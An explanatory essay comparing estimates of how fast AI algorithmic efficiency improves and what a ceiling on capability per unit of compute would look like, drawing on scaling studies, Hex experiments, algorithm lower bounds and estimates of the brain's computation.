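The measured gain from better algorithms depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because an old method can reach it with a little more compute. If the target is hard, the old method might need an absurd amount of compute, and better algorithms then seem to explain nearly all of the progress. Similarly, the advantage of the selective planner described earlier grew from modest for short plans to enormous for long ones.

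*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* similarly notes that its factor of 44 may greatly understate the progress in image recognition, because the work that first makes a capability possible can bring an astronomically larger efficiency gain than later improvements.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as its 2020 model GPT-3, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. Epoch AI estimates from these and other GPT models that the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

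### Three times a year or sixty

The standard historical estimate for language models is that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7, each year, which people usually round to 3. The original 95% interval was equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year, but a recalculation with updated data widened it to 1.5 to 64.

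In 2025 another team, also led by Anson Ho, used the capability scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The constant k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family shared the same training methods. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

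e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20 times a year. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better software has to explain more of the progress. The estimates of k come from only 12 models, four in each of three families.

The highest of the prominent estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It measures how quickly other developers match an earlier result with less compute. For each of 12 score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis index, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. At the median rate, the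 compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement gave a factor of about 60.

The rates for individual thresholds ran from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest rate is measured from xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were producing the high rates. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Their forecasts for the following year were also close, with the author expecting a 20-fold saving and the critic about 13-fold.

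The table shows how much these disagreements matter. Its last column gives the compute that would be needed, after two years of progress at each rate, to match a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

| Source | What it measures | Saving per year | Range | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
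| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, overall view | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers know that the result is possible and may be able to learn the leader's methods or train on its outputs. MIRI's estimate therefore doesn't show how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. The figure of 6 is closer to measuring that, and Ho and colleagues translate it into a gain of about 0.3 capability units a year at constant compute. For comparison, GPT-5 is about 0.56 units ahead of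 GPT-4.5.

The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could distort the estimated rate in either direction, and according to Epoch AI the true growth could be as much as nine times slower. Several estimates cluster around a factor of 3 or 4 a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three sources that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is based on prices.

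### Gains that appear only at a large scale

All these rates assume that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing one component of a small transformer at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7 times.

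This is far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern continued, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the advantage by about 2.6.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and can explain a total gain of 3,360-fold at that scale. Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the better division of compute between parameters and text that followed the Chinchilla study contributes a factor of 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

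The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The estimate for 2023 therefore extrapolates the trend by more than five orders of magnitude, and small changes in the fitted slopes change the estimate greatly. Tadepalli quotes an earlier total of 6,930-fold from the same project, about twice the revised one. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues also looked for improvements that grow with scale and found them negligible, but it had to rely on published models that differed in many ways at once. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, but not that it continues at the same rate up to 10²² FLOP.

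If they are right, whether there seems to be any progress at all can depend on which older method is used for comparison. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. If a developer trains a series of these models with ever more compute, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of about 2.

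*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of an algorithm that needs scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because T is still 10. If T then rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000, but with the old algorithms it would have reached only 1,000. Someone who saw only the increase in T might attribute the whole gain to compute.

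Historical rates of improvement may therefore overstate how much more researchers could get from a fixed amount of compute. But the same paper suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large compute budgets because their budgets were growing. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found different improvements.

Better data is another likely source of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain this, and thinks most of the progress may come from carefully filtered text and text written by other models. This explanation also fits the past year better, because capabilities rose while training compute grew little. Good data might help a small model as much as a large one, but there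 is no clear test of this yet.

### Capability per parameter

The "densing law" measures efficiency by a model's size instead of its training compute. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. If a 7-billion-parameter model matches a reference model with 14 billion, its density is 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) describes the original finding, by a group at Tsinghua University, that the highest density across 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months, a roughly 12-fold increase each year.

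Inference compute is proportional to a model's size, so a model with twice the density needs half the compute per token for the same performance. However, its training may not have been more efficient. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that a model with 50 billion parameters trained on about 5.2 trillion tokens of text would have the same loss as one with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. The smaller model would be twice as dense without any new technique, but would need 31% more training compute. Some of the rise in density may therefore come from developers using more compute for training to reduce the compute needed for inference. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately, so it measures density only relative to other models.

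*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that the number of obscure facts a model can recall per parameter hasn't grown at all. A model can reason better with fewer parameters if it learns a shorter procedure, but it has to store an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, because it can't work the fact out from anything else. Storing one of 500 plausible years takes about 9 bits. Experiments suggest that transformers store between 2 and 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could store at most about 22 billion opening years, even if it stored nothing else.

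Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested models whose sizes are public. Scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Newer models scored barely higher than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models, the score rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the densing law predicts 0.0129.

Li's selection of questions may exaggerate the role of size. He removed any question that a more capable model in a reference group got wrong and a less capable one got right, which favours questions that separate large models from small ones. But this doesn't obviously explain why newer models show no improvement, and the basic argument about storage is sound.

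This is the clearest limit in any of these measurements, but it applies more to memory than to compute. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token, so a model can know more without doing more computation per token. A model that can search the web can look facts up instead of storing them.

### Paying for an answer

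Prices are easy to observe but are a poor measure of compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware, which improved about 1.3-fold a year, and some from competition, which can lower prices without saving compute. When they included only models that anyone can download and run, to reduce the effect of competition, and also adjusted for hardware, the fall was about 3-fold a year. Tadepalli uses their figure of 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

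The price per token has fallen much faster. In the same post that estimated training efficiency, the MIRI author found that the price per million tokens from a model at a given score fell 37-fold a year at the median threshold and 82-fold a year on a weighted average.

The price of a completed task doesn't simply follow the price per token, because newer models often use many more tokens. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but an answer needs five times as many, the price of the answer only halves. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier. The newer model did better on tests when it could think before answering. It cost about the same per token but used so many more tokens that its answers were more expensive.

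So the new model was far more efficient to train but less efficient to run. A measure that counts only training compute leaves out the extra compute needed to run the model, which offsets part of the saving. Developers can also do the reverse. By an estimate that Tadepalli quotes, using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can reduce the compute needed for inference about tenfold. Neither kind of shift makes the system as a whole ten times as efficient.

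Ho and colleagues warn that test results can also change with the wording of the prompt, the amount of inference compute, and the scaffold, which is the program that gives a model its tools and decides what it does next. In a 2023 analysis listed by Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues estimated that a single improvement made after the main training run usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Someone who tests an old model with its original software and a new one with the latest tools may therefore credit the new model with gains that the old one could also have made.

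### Small models with large teachers

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model once a larger one exists to learn from. DistilBERT, an early example, learned from the larger language model BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took only 3% of BERT's compute, a 33-fold reduction if BERT's own training is left out. Together, the two took 3% more compute than BERT alone. Distillation therefore helps developers catch up, but it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same level for the first time with so little compute.

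DistilBERT shows that a much smaller network could do nearly everything BERT did, so BERT was far from the best program for its size. A developer starting from scratch would have to train BERT first, as the teacher for the smaller network, but the best program a machine could run doesn't depend on how it was produced.

You often can't tell from public information which models were trained by distillation. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude such models from their estimate of 6, but the MIRI author included them because developers do use existing models to train new ones. Both choices are reasonable for the questions they were asking.

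Benchmark results can also mislead because developers may tune newer models to well-known tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training text. A small new model can then match a large old one on the test while remaining worse at other tasks. Epoch AI suspects that this inflates the estimates only slightly, because newer models also improve on tasks that nobody tuned them for, but it gives no figure.

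### Looking for a slowdown

If software were approaching a limit, we would expect each year's saving to shrink. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found a similar slowdown in older fields of computing. It surveyed families of algorithms, which are groups of methods that solve the same problem. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known, but both rates fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already have been as fast as theory allows, or researchers may have found the easy improvements first.

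Language models show no comparable decline so far, except on Li's factual questions. Newer estimates of training efficiency are higher than older ones, but they also count post-training and easier forms of catching up, so the difference isn't evidence of acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year compared with 0.35. These rates include the effect of extra compute, and their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations where progress never sped up.

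In experiments with small transformers, the components that developers had added since 2017 made the transformer somewhat more efficient, but its loss fell no faster with extra compute than that of the early version. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend on rare new designs comparable to the transformer itself. If so, years of small gains would be weak evidence of how close the limit is, because the next such design could make models far more efficient. But their study stops at 2023 and leaves out the large savings from reasoning models.

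They also expect algorithmic progress to slow if energy, chip supplies or regulation stop compute from growing, because the largest gains appear only at large scale and researchers may not discover them without large experiments. The yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given result would then shrink, as it would near a true limit, even if much better programs for the existing machines were still possible.

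## What a ceiling on intelligence per unit of compute would look like

We need to define the limit on software more precisely to tell it apart from a shortage of ideas or chips.

### The ceiling as a curve

No single number can describe the ceiling, because the best possible result depends on how much compute there is. The ceiling is a curve:

S*(C) = the highest score that any program can reach with compute C

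The curve is well defined only once we choose the tasks, their weights and the type of machine, including its memory. The program at each point on the curve is bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense, and no real program is above the curve. The curve never falls, because a machine with more compute can run the smaller machine's best program and leave the extra compute unused.

The table shows an invented ceiling for a test of 100 problems and the scores of a laboratory's current method, which is also invented.

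| Compute | Best possible score | Best possible score per unit of compute | Score of today's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.008 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 60 |

The height of the curve is the best possible score at a given amount of compute, such as 80 problems with 10,000 units. Its slope is how much that score rises as compute increases. Here each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 problems until the score reaches the task ceiling of 100.

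The third column takes "intelligence per unit of compute" literally, which makes it misleading. It falls from 2 to 0.001 while the score rises from 20 to 100. When returns diminish like this, the smallest machine has the best ratio, so maximising it would mean building a tiny machine that could do hardly anything. The ratio is also meaningless on a scale like Elo, which has no true zero. It makes more sense to treat the ceiling as the height of the curve at a given amount of compute.

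### Upward and downward limits

Suppose the laboratory's method solves 40 problems with 10,000 units of compute. The upward question is how many problems the best program could solve with the same compute, and the answer is 80. The downward question is how little compute the best program would need to solve 40 problems, and the answer is 100 units, or 1% of what the laboratory used.

People often measure the upward gap in compute too, as the extra compute today's method would need to match the best program. The method solves 10 more problems with each tenfold increase in compute, so going from 40 to 80 would take four more orders of magnitude. The laboratory's software is therefore four orders of magnitude from the limit measured upward and two measured downward. The two distances would be equal if today's method gained as much from extra compute as the best programs do. If the method already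 solved all 100 problems, it could not improve upward, but it might still be possible to solve them with much less compute.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) argues that there must be a limit, since nobody will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. That example concerns how little compute could reproduce a fixed level of capability, whereas the paper's estimate of how far software could improve concerns how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute.

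The ceiling also depends on which compute we count. If we count only the compute used to run a program, even the table of answers described earlier would qualify. If we count only training, a developer could postpone all the learning until somebody asks a question and claim that training used no compute. If we count both, the total depends on how often people use the program. Each choice gives a different curve, and a program close to one curve may be far below another.

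### Games with a perfect score

Tic-tac-toe has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 board arrangements, so even a very small computer can store the right move for every one. The ceiling on performance therefore reaches perfect play with very little compute, and more compute cannot raise it. Checkers also has a ceiling at perfect play, but reaching it takes far more compute. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives checkers as an example of a completely solved problem, where performance cannot improve further.

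In chess, the ceiling probably keeps rising over the whole range of machines anyone could build. Hutter thinks the universe might contain just enough matter for a computer that plays perfect chess, but probably not enough for one that plays perfect Go. He adds that we can easily invent a game too hard even for a computer made from everything we could reach.

Perfect play in these games means getting the best result the opponent can't prevent. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe. Against people who make mistakes, some perfect players win more often than others because they set more traps. So if the score is the average result against ordinary players, a program that never loses may still score below the task ceiling.

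### Hex, from the smallest board upward

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game that is simple enough for programs to reach perfect play but can be made harder in small steps by enlarging the board. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, a search explores promising lines of play, and the network then learns from the stronger moves the search finds. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games to determine their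 Elo ratings.

Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on all these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero and give weaker players negative ratings. This gives the Elo scale a maximum, which it lacks in chess. The best networks won about half their games against MoHex, so they had essentially reached perfect play.

For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any of his networks achieved. On every board, these best ratings start level with random play, then rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and finally flatten out at zero. The formula for the rising part is

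Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400

where board size is the number of cells along one side. The figures in the table follow from his fitted curves.

| Board | Random play | Best rating with 10¹³ FLOP | Best rating with 10¹⁵ FLOP | Training compute for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 5×5 | −780 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 × 10¹² FLOP |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | −780 | 0 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
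| 9×9 | −1,860 | −1,640 | −620 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |

Adding one cell to each side of the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. With 10¹³ FLOP, the method plays perfectly on a 5×5 board but only slightly better than random on a 9×9 board. Someone who tested it only on small boards might have concluded that extra compute was useless.

The random-play column grows by 270 points with each step in board size. Jones writes that the increase is 500 points, but his fit gives 270, which agrees much better with the gap of about 2,000 points he mentions for the largest board.

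On the rising part of the curve, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, roughly twice the gain that Thompson and colleagues found in the historical record for chess. Jones notes that this means a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. In a much simpler game, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player that draws twice as many numbers as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. A Hex program may in effect be choosing from a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, although Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

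The match isn't perfect either. The random-number game gives 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase, while the fitted slope is 510, which gives a player with twice the compute a 71% chance of winning.

Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had discovered a key idea. He found no jumps as compute or board size increased. Progress was so regular that the curves from small boards predicted those for larger ones well. He cautions that this regularity could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

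In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that AlphaZero's Elo rating in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, also rises with the logarithm of compute if the network is the right size for the compute budget. When they trained each network until it stopped improving, the rating rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

### Why the Hex curve is not the ceiling

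Jones's curve shows the best that his networks did, so the true ceiling is at least that high and can be much higher. It is certainly much higher on the 3×3 board, where a program can find the right move in every position by working backwards from finished games. The nine cells have at most 19,683 arrangements, as in tic-tac-toe, so even at 1,000 operations per arrangement, this takes about 20 million operations. AlphaZero needs 1.4 × 10¹¹, about 7,000 times as many, to learn the same perfect play.

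On the 5×5 board, by contrast, learning needs less compute than the exhaustive method because it doesn't have to examine every position. There are up to 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, arrangements, so the exhaustive method would need about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, over 100 times what AlphaZero needs. A cleverer search might need less than either. The flat part of Jones's curve shows the game's task ceiling, but the compute at which the curve flattens depends on the method.

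Jones also measured how far training can replace search. All the programs rated above searched 64 positions before each move. When he varied that number from 1 to 512 on the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised him because he had thought search took much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might arise.

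For example, suppose one program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP for training and 1.5 × 10⁸ FLOP for each move. By Jones's rule, another program with 10¹⁶ FLOP of training could play equally well with 10⁷ FLOP per move. The first program is ten times as efficient if we count only training, and the second is 15 times as efficient if we count only running. If we count both, the first uses less compute until each has played about 64 million moves.

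### Limits that mathematicians can prove

For some tasks, we can find a limit that applies to every possible method. The standard example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Ten items can be in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Since 2²¹ is only about 2.1 million, no method can sort every list of ten items with fewer than 22 comparisons. Some methods never need more than 22, so this limit is exact.

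The same reasoning gives a limit on the score of a program that has to stop early. If all orders are equally likely, a program with k comparisons can sort at most 2ᵏ / 10! of the lists correctly. That is 29% with 20 comparisons, 58% with 21 and 100% with 22. Each extra comparison doubles the limit until it reaches the task ceiling, so returns increase instead of diminishing. This happens because a nearly sorted list counts as a failure, and a score that gave partial credit would produce a different curve.

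The minimum for sorting 1,000 items is 8,530 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 499,500. Mergesort, which repeatedly splits the list, sorts the parts and merges them, needs at most 8,977, so it can't be improved by more than about 5%. But a proof of this kind limits only the operations it covers, and this one assumes that the program gets information about the items only by comparing them. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a program can count how often each number occurs and write out the sorted list without comparing anything.

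No one yet knows the minimum number of operations needed to multiply two matrices. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their compute multiplying such grids. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n grids. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method in which the number of operations grows only as n^2.81, and later methods have lowered the exponent further. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10¹² operations, Strassen's takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹, and any method needs at least 10⁸.

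Nobody knows how much of this remaining gap researchers can close, and some of the progress is only theoretical. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, a survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, an important method from 1990 and its successors appear to have no working implementations, because they pay off only for impractically large matrices.

### Algorithms that are already at their best

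Sherry and Thompson found that almost half of the 113 families of algorithms they studied had improved very little or not at all. One possible reason they gave was that some families were already optimal, but they didn't check how many. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a master's thesis that Thompson supervised, compared the fastest known algorithm in each family with the best proven limit on speed. In 64% of the families the two match, and in another 15% only a small gap remains. Only four of the 113 have room for an exponential improvement.

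"Optimal" has a narrow meaning in these figures, so they don't show that computer science is close to finished. Liu counts an algorithm as optimal if its running time grows at the same rate as the limit, even if it is 50 times slower than the limit at every input size. She also includes only methods that always give an exact answer, and she judges them by their slowest case. A program that accepts a slightly imperfect answer can do far better than the limit for exact methods suggests, as the earlier travelling salesman results showed.

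Some of the limits also depend on unproven conjectures. Sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare DNA, finds the fewest single-letter changes that turn one string into another. The best known methods take time that grows roughly with the square of the strings' length. Researchers proved in 2015 that no method can do substantially better if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, as most computer scientists believe. If one of the candidate refutations of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, the strong version is false too, and the 2015 proof no longer establishes a limit, though that wouldn't by itself give anyone a faster method.

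Yampolskiy's *Efficiency Theory* (2011) tries to extend limits like these to intelligence in general. He defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force (trying every possible answer). To sort ten items, brute force might have to try 3.6 million orders, while the most intelligent possible design needs 22 comparisons. He argues that a proof of P ≠ NP would show that intelligence has an upper limit, because no algorithm could solve certain problems efficiently.

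His definition is useful because it makes the ceiling measurable for a single task. But the conclusion about P ≠ NP is too strong because, as Branwen pointed out, such limits don't cover approximate answers. Most of what we call intelligence, such as choosing a good experiment or explaining an idea clearly, can't be stated exactly enough for anyone to prove a useful limit.

### Problems with no fastest program

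The curve S*(C) assumes that there is a best program for every amount of compute. A theorem that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967 seems to contradict this, because it shows that some problems have no fastest program. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) describes a version in which any program that solves a certain problem in T(n) steps, on inputs of size n, can be replaced by one that takes only about log T(n) steps. If the original takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, the new one takes about 2ⁿ on large inputs. The new program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end. This can continue forever only if the problem is so hard that every program for it is extremely slow.

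Blum constructed these problems to have this property. *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (Monroe, 2009) discusses whether natural problems have it too. Some researchers suspect a mild version in matrix multiplication. There is already a proof that no method of Strassen's type is the best of that type. The exponents of such methods could keep falling toward a limit (2.5, 2.45, 2.43 and so on) without any method reaching it. Monroe also considers a much larger speedup for a group of problems in logic, but a proof that it exists would imply P ≠ NP, so nobody is likely to find one soon.

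A fixed, finite machine has a best program even for Blum's problems, each of which has an endless sequence of faster and faster programs. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that these programs get larger as they get faster. Eventually the next one doesn't fit on the machine, and one of the programs that do fit has the best score.

Because of Blum's theorem, the ceiling on a machine's score could rise sharply as its memory grows, even if the number of operations per second stayed the same, since a completely different and much faster program may fit on the machine for the first time. The theorem also makes the ceiling harder to find, because no program can list the whole sequence of faster and faster programs.

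Hutter avoids the theorem by considering only programs that provably solve the problem and have a provable time limit. He describes a single algorithm that searches for such proofs while running the fastest program it has found so far. For any well-defined problem, the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest of these programs, plus a fixed time that doesn't depend on the size of the input.

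In theory, we already have an algorithm that is always close to the ceiling for large enough inputs. But the fixed amount of time is enormous. If the proof for the best program is 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰² steps. That is too many for any computer that will ever exist, so the algorithm is useless in practice even though it is almost optimal by the usual mathematical standard.

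### What fits in memory

A limit on a language model's memory is easy to prove. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, so no training method can make a parameter hold more than 16 bits of information.

Real models store much less. The cleanest way to measure this is to train a model on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the model has to memorise every bit. The experiments mentioned in the discussion of factual knowledge suggest that transformers store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, an eighth to a quarter of the limit.

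Suppose we want a model to know a billion unrelated facts of 9 bits each. It would need 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, 2.25 billion at 4 bits, and about 560 million at the limit of 16 bits. In each case, the ceiling on how many facts the model can hold rises in proportion to its parameters until it holds all billion.

The 16-bit limit applies to any program that uses the same memory. The range of 2 to 4 bits comes from measurements of transformers trained in the usual ways, and a better design might exceed it. Some of the difference may be unavoidable, because a model also needs parameters to find the right fact when someone asks for it. If a developer can store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 without losing any facts, the same knowledge needs only a quarter of the memory, even though each parameter still holds the same amount of knowledge.

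### Signs that a ceiling is near

If AI software were approaching its ceiling, the first sign might be that scores stopped rising when developers added compute. But scores also stop rising when a system reaches the task ceiling, as Jones's programs did on the small boards, or when a method reaches its own limit. Each of his networks improved for a while and then levelled off, often well short of perfect play, while a larger network kept improving. Anyone who watched only one of the smaller networks could easily have mistaken its limit for the limit of the game.

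Another sign would be that each software improvement was smaller than the one before. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that an AI system could improve itself infinitely many times and still become only a limited amount more intelligent. If the gains are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they never add up to more than 2. Yampolskiy replies that gains can also shrink forever and add up to any amount. If they are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total passes 10 after 12,367 steps and keeps growing. The first few gains in the two series look similar. On a fixed machine the total must have a limit, but we can't tell from shrinking gains alone whether the remaining ones would add up to a little or a lot.

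The pace of discovery is no more reliable a sign of a ceiling. Algorithm research has declined since the 1970s, and according to Liu, researchers improved only 7% of known algorithm families in the 2010s. Her results suggest that many families had reached their limits. But *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* suggests that researchers may have turned to approximate methods. It also finds that algorithms improve through large, infrequent jumps, so a family can improve greatly after many years without progress.

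Steady progress doesn't show that the ceiling is far away. Forethought models research as getting gradually less productive as software approaches the ceiling, but warns that this could be wrong in either direction. Progress might become difficult long before the ceiling, perhaps because further gains need experiments too large for the available compute. Or research might stay almost as productive as it is now until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, in which case there would be little warning.

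If very different methods all reached the same score and none could get past it, that would be stronger evidence of a ceiling. In Hex, the learned networks and MoHex work differently but are equally strong because both play essentially perfectly. We can be sure of this only because MoHex is known to play perfectly. Chatbots from several companies may get similar scores simply because the companies use the same network design, similar training text and each other's published ideas.

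We could also look for smaller programs that do the same job, like DistilBERT. If nobody finds one, there may be none, or people may have looked in the wrong place, since even a very long search covers almost none of the possible programs.

Only a proof can show conclusively that there is a ceiling, and it may come very late. By 1968, researchers had a method for aligning two sequences of length n in time proportional to n². It took another 47 years to prove that no substantially faster method exists, and the proof still depends on a conjecture. Until then, researchers could not tell from their failed attempts whether a faster method was impossible or just undiscovered.

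## The brain as a point of comparison

Nobody has proved where the ceiling lies for intelligence in general, but if the brain works by computation, human-level intelligence is possible with a finite amount of compute. Knowing how much computation a brain does would then give us a lower bound on the ceiling.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. That software might be very hard to create, and better software might need much less compute. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only other bridge in town is made of steel. If you can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, you may become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you won't know the smallest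 number that would do.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's compute

The mechanistic method adds up the work of the brain's parts. Neurons are cells that send each other electrical pulses across connections called synapses. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published his research, puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 pulses per second:

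10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program also has to compute when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, this gives the same range. He thinks the compute needed for learning plausibly falls within that range too, since some of the processes involved are slow. He expects other kinds of signal in the brain to add little.

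The main uncertainty is how much biological detail matters. Scaling up one neural-network model of a single neuron could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a program may not need to imitate each one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

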